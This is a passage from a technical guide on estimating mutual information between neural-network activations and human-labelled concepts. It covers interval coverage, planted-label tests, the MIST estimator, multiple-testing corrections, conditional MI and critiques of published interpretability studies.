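One way to make the problem higher-dimensional is to keep the rule fixed and give the estimator more neurons, for instance 1, 10, 100 and then all 768. The true MI stays the same as long as the relevant neuron is included. For Ross's estimator, this test would reveal the large shortfall in high dimensions that the drift check misses.

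The analyst can also make the rule depend on more coordinates, for example by basing it on u₁u₂ + u₃u₄, where the u's are four principal components. If the components are roughly symmetric around zero, a linear probe will find almost none of this information, while the formula still gives its exact amount. A weighted sum of 100 neurons is still only one coordinate for a linear probe, because it is a single direction.

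A logistic rule favours linear probes, so a fair comparison between methods also needs rules of other shapes, such as one where the concept is likely only at intermediate activations. All methods should run on the same simulated data sets, so that differences in their results don't come from differences in the data. Three strengths, three prevalences and three shapes make 27 combinations. At 10 seconds per interval, 500 data sets per combination would take about 38 hours, and 100 would take 7.5 hours. Even if a method is perfectly calibrated, one or two of the 27 results will probably fall outside the expected range by chance.

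If the coverage is too low, the analyst can widen the intervals until coverage reaches 95% in the worst combination. For the estimator with a bias of −0.06 bits, the intervals would have to extend 4.6 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. The wider intervals have adequate coverage for rules like the planted ones, but not necessarily for others.

### What planted labels cannot show

The analyst doesn't know the real concept's rule, P(C = 1 | T = t). An estimator may have 95% coverage for every smooth rule in the test and still fail on a concept that depends on fine detail, such as the one present in every other of 500 narrow bands. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if a method misses a simple planted relationship in these activations, there is little reason to trust it with a real one of similar strength.

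Training a probe on the real labels, recalibrating it and using its predictions as p(t) can bring the test closer to the real concept. The planted labels then have about the same prevalence as the real ones, but they reproduce only the relationship with the activations that the probe learned, so the test can't detect what the probe missed.

Planted labels are also partly random. If the input fully determines the real concept and the whole layer preserves the input, the true MI is H(C), however hard the concept is to extract. A planted rule with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't resemble this case. The test also can't reveal errors in the human labels, and its results apply to a population exactly like the pool, which may differ from the inputs the network will receive elsewhere.

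### Published tests on real data

Researchers have built several tests that use real data with known MI, but mainly to measure the accuracy of estimates rather than the coverage of intervals. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) pairs images or texts that share only their class. If the classes are equally common and perfectly recognisable, the MI between the paired items equals the entropy of the class. Ryu and colleagues added random errors to the shared information in this benchmark so that they could set the MI anywhere from 2 to 10 bits. Foresti and colleagues used the same idea to build their image pairs.

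The benchmark requires classes to be perfectly recognisable. To meet this requirement for film reviews, its designers suggest fine-tuning the sentence embeddings on the class label, but that changes the activations under study. Planted labels don't require this, because the rule already includes the uncertainty.

The closest precedent for planting a two-valued label is a test of LMI, the estimator that compresses each vector first. *MIST* reports that LMI's developers resampled handwritten digits and protein embeddings to match binary variables with a chosen correlation. The embeddings had 1,024 dimensions, and the MI ranged from 0 to 1 bit.

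*Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) compares five estimators on Llama-3 13B and BERT embeddings of positive and negative film reviews. In one of the Llama tests, the true MI was about 0.9, and the estimates ranged from 0.43 ± 0.03 to 1.23 ± 0.02, with the closest at 0.83 ± 0.01. If we treat the ± figures as standard errors, none of the five 95% intervals contains 0.9, so a small spread does not guarantee calibration.

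### A network that predicts its own intervals

German Gritsai, Megan Richards and colleagues report the most extensive measurements of coverage in *MIST*, where they trained the network mentioned earlier that predicts MI directly from a data set. They built on *Meta-Statistical Learning*, in which Peyrard and Cho (2025) proposed treating an entire data set as a single training example.

Gritsai and colleagues trained MIST on about 625,000 synthetic distributions with known MI. They started from normal distributions, heavier-tailed Student distributions and variables with uniform noise, then stretched or bent many of them in ways that leave the MI unchanged. Each data set had 10 to 500 samples in 2 to 32 dimensions.

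One version of the network predicts a single value. The other, MIST-QR, predicts any requested quantile q̂ of the MI and learns by minimising the loss

max(τ(q − q̂), (1 − τ)(q̂ − q)),

where q is the true MI and τ is the requested quantile. For τ = 0.975, guessing too low costs 39 times as much as guessing too high by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when 97.5% of the true values fall below the prediction. The predictions for τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.975 form a 95% interval.

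The network learns to predict the true MI from a data set, so these quantiles are closer to those of a Bayesian posterior, with the training collection as the prior. Gritsai and colleagues instead describe them as approximating the sampling distribution of the MI estimate. The intervals' coverage can be right on average over the training collection and still be wrong for any particular distribution in it. For example, 95% average coverage could mean 100% on half of the distributions and 90% on the other half.

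Gritsai and colleagues compared MIST-QR's intervals with bootstrap intervals for KSG. On test data from families of distributions used in training, MIST-QR's predicted quantiles matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly. The researchers judged them still well calibrated on families not used in training. KSG's intervals were much worse in both cases. However, the bootstrap is known to fail for KSG, so this is a weak baseline. A comparison with Holmes and Nemenman's subsampling method would have been more informative.

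The paper also reports that nominal 95% intervals from the MIST models contained the true MI about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as KSG's. The MIST intervals were still clearly too narrow.

Another check gives a less favourable picture of MIST-QR. The range from τ = 0 to τ = 1 should always contain the true MI:

| Test data | True MI below the range | True MI above the range | True MI inside |
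|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar families (1,080 data sets) | 9.6% | 4.3% | 86% |
| Unfamiliar families (1,260 data sets) | 15.8% | 27.5% | 57% |

A 95% interval lies inside this full range, except in the about 1% of data sets where the predicted quantiles were out of order. The interval's coverage therefore can't be much above 86% on familiar families or 57% on unfamiliar ones. Across both groups, the full range contained the true MI in 70% of cases, which seems inconsistent with the 80% figure. This may be because the 80% figure also includes the other version of the network.

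The direction of the errors fits the Bayesian interpretation. The median MI was 1.40 in the training data, 1.03 in the familiar test data and 2.36 in the unfamiliar test data. The network's ranges stayed near the values typical of its training data, so they were more often too high for the familiar test data and too low for the unfamiliar test data.

The unfamiliar families combined dependence structure and transformation in new ways, but they came from the same three basic distributions as the training data. Real activations could differ from the training data much more.

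### Limits of MIST for concept labels

MIST did not cover discrete variables, so its published calibration is not evidence about a present-or-absent concept label. Gritsai and colleagues list discrete distributions among the cases that may be difficult for it. MIST would also need to be more accurate. With 300 to 500 samples, the median squared error of MIST-QR corresponds to an error of about 0.08 nats on familiar families and 0.35 nats on unfamiliar ones. The larger error is about half the maximum MI for a two-valued concept, although many of those distributions had far more MI than that maximum.

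High dimensions worsened the network's performance on unfamiliar distributions. When Gritsai and colleagues trained it only on smaller problems, it still handled more dimensions for families of distributions it had seen in training, but performed poorly when the distribution was also new. They recommend first projecting the data to fewer than 32 dimensions, which would discard most of the coordinates in a 768-neuron layer.

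MIST also failed two of three consistency tests on images of handwritten digits. Two independent pairs of images should have twice the MI of one pair, and adding a more heavily masked copy of an image should not change the MI. In both tests, the ratios between MIST's estimates varied widely instead of staying near the correct value. MIST approximately passed the third test, which was on independence.

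Gritsai and colleagues flag unfamiliar data by measuring how far the network's internal summary of a data set lies from those of its training examples. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the squared error but only −0.32 with coverage, so it is reasonably useful for spotting when the estimate may be poor but a weak guide to whether the interval can be trusted.

An analyst could instead train a similar network on planted labels, using data sets drawn from the activations under study. Training MIST took less than four hours on one GPU. The new network's intervals would be calibrated for the planted rules, but their coverage for the real concept would still depend on how closely that concept resembled one of the rules.

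### The evidence for each kind of interval

Few of the methods have a published coverage rate for MI:

| Interval | What the tests measured | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling with KSG | Holmes and Nemenman compared the standard error from one normal sample with the scatter of 100,000 others | not reported |
| Dirichlet-process posterior | Al-Labadi and colleagues measured squared error (2021) and performance as an independence test (2020) | not reported |
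| Gaussian mixture with bootstrap | Piras and colleagues checked error bars on simulated data | described as statistically correct |
| Held-out loss of a probe | Large-sample theory applies to the probe's expected lower bound | not reported |
| Bootstrap with KSG | *MIST* used it as a baseline | about half that of MIST |
| Learned quantiles | *MIST* tested familiar and unfamiliar families | about 80% for the MIST models; at most about 86% and 57% for MIST-QR |

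The missing figures don't mean that the first methods are worse than the last. When bias is small, a standard error as accurate as Holmes and Nemenman's implies good coverage, but they checked its accuracy on only one normal distribution. The mixture bootstrap has passed a wider range of tests, though mostly on data that suited it.

Analysts can test the intervals from a Dirichlet-process posterior in two ways. In the first, they draw many distributions from the prior and one data set from each. Correctly computed 95% credible intervals must then contain the true MI 95% of the time on average, so a lower figure points to an error in the code or in an approximation. In the second, they fix one distribution, draw many data sets from it, and count how often the intervals contain its true MI. Most users want to know this second figure, but even a correctly computed posterior can fail this test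 if the prior is a poor match for the distribution.

The interval from a held-out loss is a special case because a probe's estimate can only be too low on average. If the estimate is 0.06 bits too low and the standard error is 0.02 bits, the two-sided interval has the same 15% coverage as before, but the one-sided lower limit would be below the true MI in practically every repetition. For a probe, the planted-label test should therefore measure both how often the lower limit is below the true MI, which should be at least 95% of the time, and how far below it the limit usually lies.

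## Comparing layers, neurons and concepts

Researchers usually estimate MI to make comparisons, such as whether a concept is easier to find in one layer than in another, or which of several thousand neurons responds to it most. Intervals that are accurate for each estimate can still mislead when the estimates are compared.

### Two layers on the same inputs

Suppose an analyst estimates the MI between a concept and one direction in each of two layers, using the same 2,000 inputs. The estimates are 0.40 bits for layer A and 0.44 bits for layer B. Splitting the inputs into four parts of 500 gives:

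| Part | Layer A (bits) | Layer B (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The standard errors are 0.0196 bits for A and 0.0178 for B. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.026 bits and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.09, so the layers might not differ at all. But the estimates rise and fall together, because an input that is ambiguous in one layer tends to be ambiguous in the other. The variance of the difference is

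σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B,

where r is the correlation between the two errors. The last column of the table takes this correlation into account automatically. Its standard error is only 0.006 bits. Four parts give a rough standard error, so the interval needs a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96, but it still runs from 0.02 to 0.06 bits. In practice the analyst would use several different splits, as for a single estimate.

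A bootstrap for probes can use the same idea. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) compares how accurately probes infer patients' race from vectors that a language model exports. Each bootstrap sample uses the same patients, and the same records for each patient, for both methods compared.

Pairing removes noise that the layers share, but not a bias that differs between them. In the earlier example of one informative neuron among many noisy ones, Ross's estimator averaged 0.45 bits with 10 neurons and 0.28 with 100, although the true MI was 0.486 bits in both cases. A paired interval for the difference between two such layers would be narrow and centred near 0.17 bits, when the true difference is zero.

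### Concepts of different prevalence

Dividing the MI by H(C) gives the share of the uncertainty about a concept that the activation removes. This share and the MI itself can rank neurons in opposite orders:

| Neuron | Prevalence of the concept | MI (bits) | Share of H(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example neuron | 50% | 0.486 | 49% |
| The example neuron | 1% | 0.027 | 33% |
| A perfect detector | 1% | 0.081 | 100% |

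MI measures how much the neuron reveals about the concept on an average input, while the share measures how close the neuron comes to determining whether the concept is present. Analysts need the share when searching for detectors of rare concepts, but a report should give both.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) added one of nine concepts to a language model's activations and asked the model to pick the concept from a list. The mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts was 1.66 bits, or 52% of the 3.17-bit maximum.

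Normalising also magnifies errors for rare concepts. With 20 bins and 2,000 inputs, the binned estimate for a neuron unrelated to the concept averages about 0.007 bits. That is 0.7% of the entropy of a balanced concept but more than 8% of the entropy of a concept present in 1% of inputs.

Some estimators have a large bias even for balanced concepts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much the most important input features reduce uncertainty about a label. For each input, it takes the share of the five nearest neighbours that have the label as a probability, computes the entropy, and averages over inputs. If the features are unrelated to a balanced label, the five neighbours still split unevenly by chance, so the average entropy is about 0.83 bits instead of 1. Unrelated features would therefore appear to reduce the uncertainty by about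 17%. Comparisons between sets of features may still be valid, because the bias affects all of them, but the percentages are unreliable.

### Searching through thousands of neurons

If none of 4,096 neurons has information about a concept, testing each one at the 5% level will produce about 205 significant results. Searching over concepts as well makes the number much larger. Knauer and colleagues had 4,608 neurons and 660 diagnostic codes, which make about 3 million pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level without correction would produce about 152,000 significant results by chance.

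The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 4,096 neurons, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.000012, and a permutation test needs at least 81,919 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) applied this correction to 98,304 neurons in a search for those that distinguish original prose from AI-written text. It used t-tests, which compare averages, so it could have missed neurons that differ only in how much their activations vary.

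A max-statistic correction needs far fewer shuffles, only a few hundred, and accounts for correlations between neurons. After each shuffle of the labels, the analyst re-estimates the MI of every neuron and keeps only the highest value. An estimate from the unshuffled labels is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Knauer and colleagues used this method and applied each shuffle to all concepts at once, which also preserves the correlations between concepts. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had significant MI.

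Both corrections limit the chance of even one false positive. An analyst who will follow up every result can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results kept. The usual procedure sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and keeps all results up to that rank.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't change the estimates, so the highest ones are still usually too high. The analyst can fix this by choosing neurons on one part of the data and re-estimating their MI on another, keeping each document wholly in one part. For ten chosen neurons, intervals of ±2.81 standard errors contain all ten true values at least 95% of the time, provided the estimator has little bias.

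Choosing the prompt or layer with the highest MI causes the same inflation. The 1.66 bits in *Latent Introspection* is the highest result from 24 prompting conditions. In another condition, the MI rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document about introspection. These figures still support the conclusion that the model has some access to the injected concept, but 1.66 bits is not typical.

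Studies of depth often report how much of the best layer's information remains in the last layer. Suppose 31 layers all have a true MI of 0.40 bits, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The highest estimate will average about 0.44 bits, so the last layer will seem to have lost about 9% of the information.

*When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* investigates an earlier claim by the same researchers that may have had this problem. They had estimated how much information a protein language model's activations carry about the measured effects of mutations. They found that, between the peak and final layers, the model lost more information about interactions among three or four mutations than about simpler effects, with a difference of −0.107. A replication with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the sign of the difference changed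 with the method of creating mismatched pairs for the critic.

Comparing the groups at one fixed layer gave more stable results. Under one pairing method, the scatter relative to the average fell by a factor of two or three. Under another it fell about a hundredfold, but mostly because the original average was close to zero. Choosing the peak therefore explains only part of the instability. Retraining explains some of the rest. For one combination of layer and mutation sites, the original run gave −0.064 nats and the replication gave 0.623. Reruns on two computers with different graphics processors reproduced both values exactly. An interval based only on resampled inputs would not include the variation from retraining.

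### When one concept stands in for another

Concepts often occur together, so a neuron that responds to one will have information about others. Suppose 1,000 images contain the following combinations, and a neuron either fires or doesn't:

| Car | Wheel | Images | Neuron fires | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| present | absent | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| absent | present | 100 | 10 | 10% |
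| absent | absent | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Across all images, with or without a car, the neuron fires on 74% of those with a wheel and 26% of those without one. Its MI with "wheel" is 1 − 0.827 = 0.173 bits, which would be highly significant in a permutation test on 1,000 images. But among images with a car, the neuron fires equally often with and without a wheel, and the same is true among images without a car.

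The conditional MI used earlier for data from several sources also works here, with the second concept in place of the source:

I(T;C₁|C₂) = Σ p(c₂) I(T;C₁|C₂ = c₂).

Here I(T;wheel|car) is zero, while I(T;car|wheel) is 0.358 bits. The chain rule connects these values to the neuron's total information about both concepts:

I(T;car) + I(T;wheel|car) = 0.531 + 0 = 0.531 bits

I(T;wheel) + I(T;car|wheel) = 0.173 + 0.358 = 0.531 bits.

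Selectivity measures that use ordinary MI can understate a neuron's selectivity when concepts occur together. Knauer and colleagues define a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of the neuron's total normalised MI with all concepts. With "car" and "wheel" as the only concepts, the neuron's selectivity for "car" is 0.531/0.704, or 75%, although it doesn't respond to wheels. Adding more concepts that occur with cars would lower the figure further.

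To estimate conditional MI for a continuous activation and two-valued concepts, an analyst can apply Ross's estimator separately to inputs with and without C₂, then average. For a permutation test, the shuffles must also stay within each group. *HiMaCon* (2025), a study of robot manipulation, uses another identity:

I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Z) − I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

It estimates each term with MINE. The identity is exact, but the errors of four separately trained critics may not cancel, so grouping is safer when the known concept has only a few values.

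Conditioning works badly when two concepts almost always occur together. If the labels for "car" and "wheel" differed on only 10 of the 1,000 images, those 10 would provide nearly all the evidence about which concept the neuron responds to. Conditional MI can also exceed ordinary MI. A neuron that fires when exactly one of two independent, balanced concepts is present has no information about either alone, but a full bit about each once the other is known. And conditioning on "car" can't rule out that the neuron responds to a third, unlabelled concept, such as a road.

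### Leakage in concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-labelled concepts and then uses those predictions to perform its task. People can inspect the concepts and correct mistakes. Leakage occurs when the predicted concepts carry extra information, for example when the value for "large beak" is slightly higher whenever the bird is a raven.

Researchers were measuring these representations with information theory before the current leakage scores existed. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) represented each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which they expected to preserve more information. They tracked the vectors' MI with the input and with the task. They also clustered each concept's vectors, computed the score 1 − H(C|cluster)/H(C), and averaged it over different numbers of clusters.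 With one input per cluster, the score is 1 even for random labels, as with bins that are too narrow, so the average overstates how well the vectors match the concept.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat the extra information as a defect. For a true concept c, the model's prediction ĉ and the task label Y, their score for leakage from the task is

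max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y)).

A similar score measures leakage between concepts. MI was estimated using KSG with three nearest neighbours on test sets from three synthetic data sets, and the 95% intervals came from five repeated evaluations or training runs. These intervals account for variation between runs but not for any bias that all the runs share.

As a check, they trained models that can't leak because each concept is strictly 0 or 1 and the concepts and task are trained separately. The scores for these models were not significantly different from zero. They then compared the scores with the results of an intervention that replaces predicted concepts with their true labels. Two models trained on coloured shapes had perfect accuracy on both concepts and task, but after the intervention one lost no task accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The second model depended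 on information that the true labels don't contain.

Across six versions of the data sets, the correlation between task leakage and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Parisini and colleagues call it significant in all six, but the p-value for one was 0.059. Task leakage predicted the loss better than an older score in all six versions, but leakage between concepts did so in only three. The main conclusion still holds, because the scores detect a problem that accuracy misses and the intervention confirms it.

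A score of zero is weaker evidence. By the chain rule, the difference in the formula equals

I(ĉ;Y|c) − I(c;Y|ĉ).

The first term is the leaked information, and the second is the task information the model lost by predicting the concept imperfectly. A model that leaks 0.1 bits and loses 0.1 bits would therefore score zero. The conditional MI I(ĉ;Y|c) would measure leakage directly.

For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues compared the MI of 16-dimensional vectors only with that of other such vectors. They didn't subtract the MI of a two-valued concept from that of a vector, because the estimator's bias depends on the dimension. On this measure, stronger training on the concept labels increased each vector's information about its own concept, but also about the other concepts.

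### Estimates from language models

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reported that a reasoning model's activations suddenly become more informative about the correct answer at certain tokens, often "Wait", "Hmm" or "So". They used activations from the whole last layer on 100 maths problems and gave no uncertainty intervals.

They used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of estimating MI itself. HSIC measures whether inputs with similar activations also have similar answers. Similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by a bandwidth. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that MI is not in general an increasing function of HSIC, because rescaling a variable changes HSIC but not MI. A peak in HSIC could therefore come from a change in the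 size of the activations. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which also looks for peaks, warns that a badly chosen bandwidth destroys the signal.

Qian and colleagues report average HSIC values as high as 4.04, but HSIC cannot exceed 1 with the formula and similarity measure they give, so their figures must be on another scale. They count a token as a peak if its value is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. Normally distributed noise would produce about 1.8 such peaks in 508 tokens, and one of their models averaged only 2.57. Another averaged 24.5, which is harder to attribute to chance, although skewed noise would produce more peaks than normally distributed noise.

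Their intervention is better evidence that words like "Wait" help the models reason. Preventing the models from writing the peak tokens reduced accuracy on maths problems, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. Equally common words would have been a fairer comparison than random tokens. The experiment also doesn't show that the activations at words like "Wait" have unusually high MI with the answer.

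*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) handles uncertainty more carefully. It estimates MI between continuous representations with KSG and uses Holmes and Nemenman's variance method instead of the bootstrap. For N samples, it also gives a conservative limit of √(N/2) dimensions and a liberal limit of N/5. Even the conservative limit can be too loose. It allows 768 neurons with about 1.2 million inputs, but in the earlier example two million inputs gave only about 0.17 of the true 0.486 bits.

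Studies of sparse autoencoders often use measures other than MI. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features to human labels by F1, which combines the share of inputs activating the feature that have the concept with the share of inputs having the concept that activate the feature. F1 can be high even when a feature carries no information about the concept. For example, a feature that is always active has an F1 of 0.89 for a concept present in 80% of images, but zero MI with that concept. The study also uses a more demanding test, changing one attribute of an image and checking whether the matched features respond in the right direction.

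### Presence and use

A network need not use the information in its activations. Two neurons can have the same MI with a concept, but if later layers give one of them a weight of zero, only the other affects the output. A neuron can also affect the output without having any information about the concept on its own. In the earlier example of a layer with correlated noise, neuron B alone had no such information, but a network could subtract it from neuron A to remove noise, and changing B would then change the output.

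Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information an activation carries about a concept. The experimenter replaces the activation with the one from a different input, lets the rest of the network run normally, and measures the change in the output. The two inputs should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. The size of the effect needs its own uncertainty interval, preferably computed from paired differences over many inputs. A null result can mislead, because another neuron may supply the same information.

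Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show why an apparent difference inside a network needs testing. They studied how five language models copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and whether they do this differently for common and rare tokens. An automated search for the connections that matter to the task found different sets of connections for different token frequency bands. But a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the full sets' performance in all but the smallest model, and swapping activations between bands showed that the activations were interchangeable. The different sets are therefore not evidence that the models use a separate mechanism for rare tokens. The tests did detect separate mechanisms in small networks trained to have them, which makes the negative result more credible.

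Some studies test whether a model uses information without intervening on the model. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, examined how a model processes questions that were in its training data. At each layer, they measured how much better a linear probe predicts the next token than a baseline that ignores the activations, and called this decodable information. They then replaced the probe with the model's own output layer and called the result used information.

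Further training changed the decodable information by between −0.10 and +0.05 nats. Two reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for reconstructing the text, lowered the used information by as much as 0.83 nats. With one of these methods, the used information at the last layer fell by 0.18 to 0.20 nats less for questions from the training data than for other questions. Dai and colleagues gave 95% intervals for such differences and kept all tokens of a question in the same fold.

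The contrast between the two groups of questions is convincing, but "used" is too strong a word for the measure. Later layers can use information that the output layer can't yet decode. The output layer also wasn't recalibrated, so some of the 0.83 nats may reflect overconfidence rather than lost access to information. Dai and colleagues therefore added activation patching and traced the effect to the middle layers.

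*Latent Introspection* avoids part of this difficulty because the experimenters chose which concept to inject. The MI between that choice and the model's answer reflects a causal effect of the injection. It doesn't show that the model uses the same activations when the concept comes from a text rather than an injection.

### What to report

A comparison of layers, neurons or concepts should include:

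- the activations, labels and input distribution, with the number of dimensions, inputs and independent units;
- the estimator and its settings, and whether the analyst chose them on separate data;
- MI in bits with an interval, next to H(C) and I/H(C);
- an interval for each difference, from the same inputs and the same splits;
- the number of neurons, layers, concepts and prompts searched, the correction for multiple tests, and new estimates on fresh data for any that were selected;
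- conditional MI given the concepts that most often occur with the one under study;
- results on shuffled labels and on planted labels with known MI;
- the effect of an intervention, with its interval, if the claim is that the network uses the concept.
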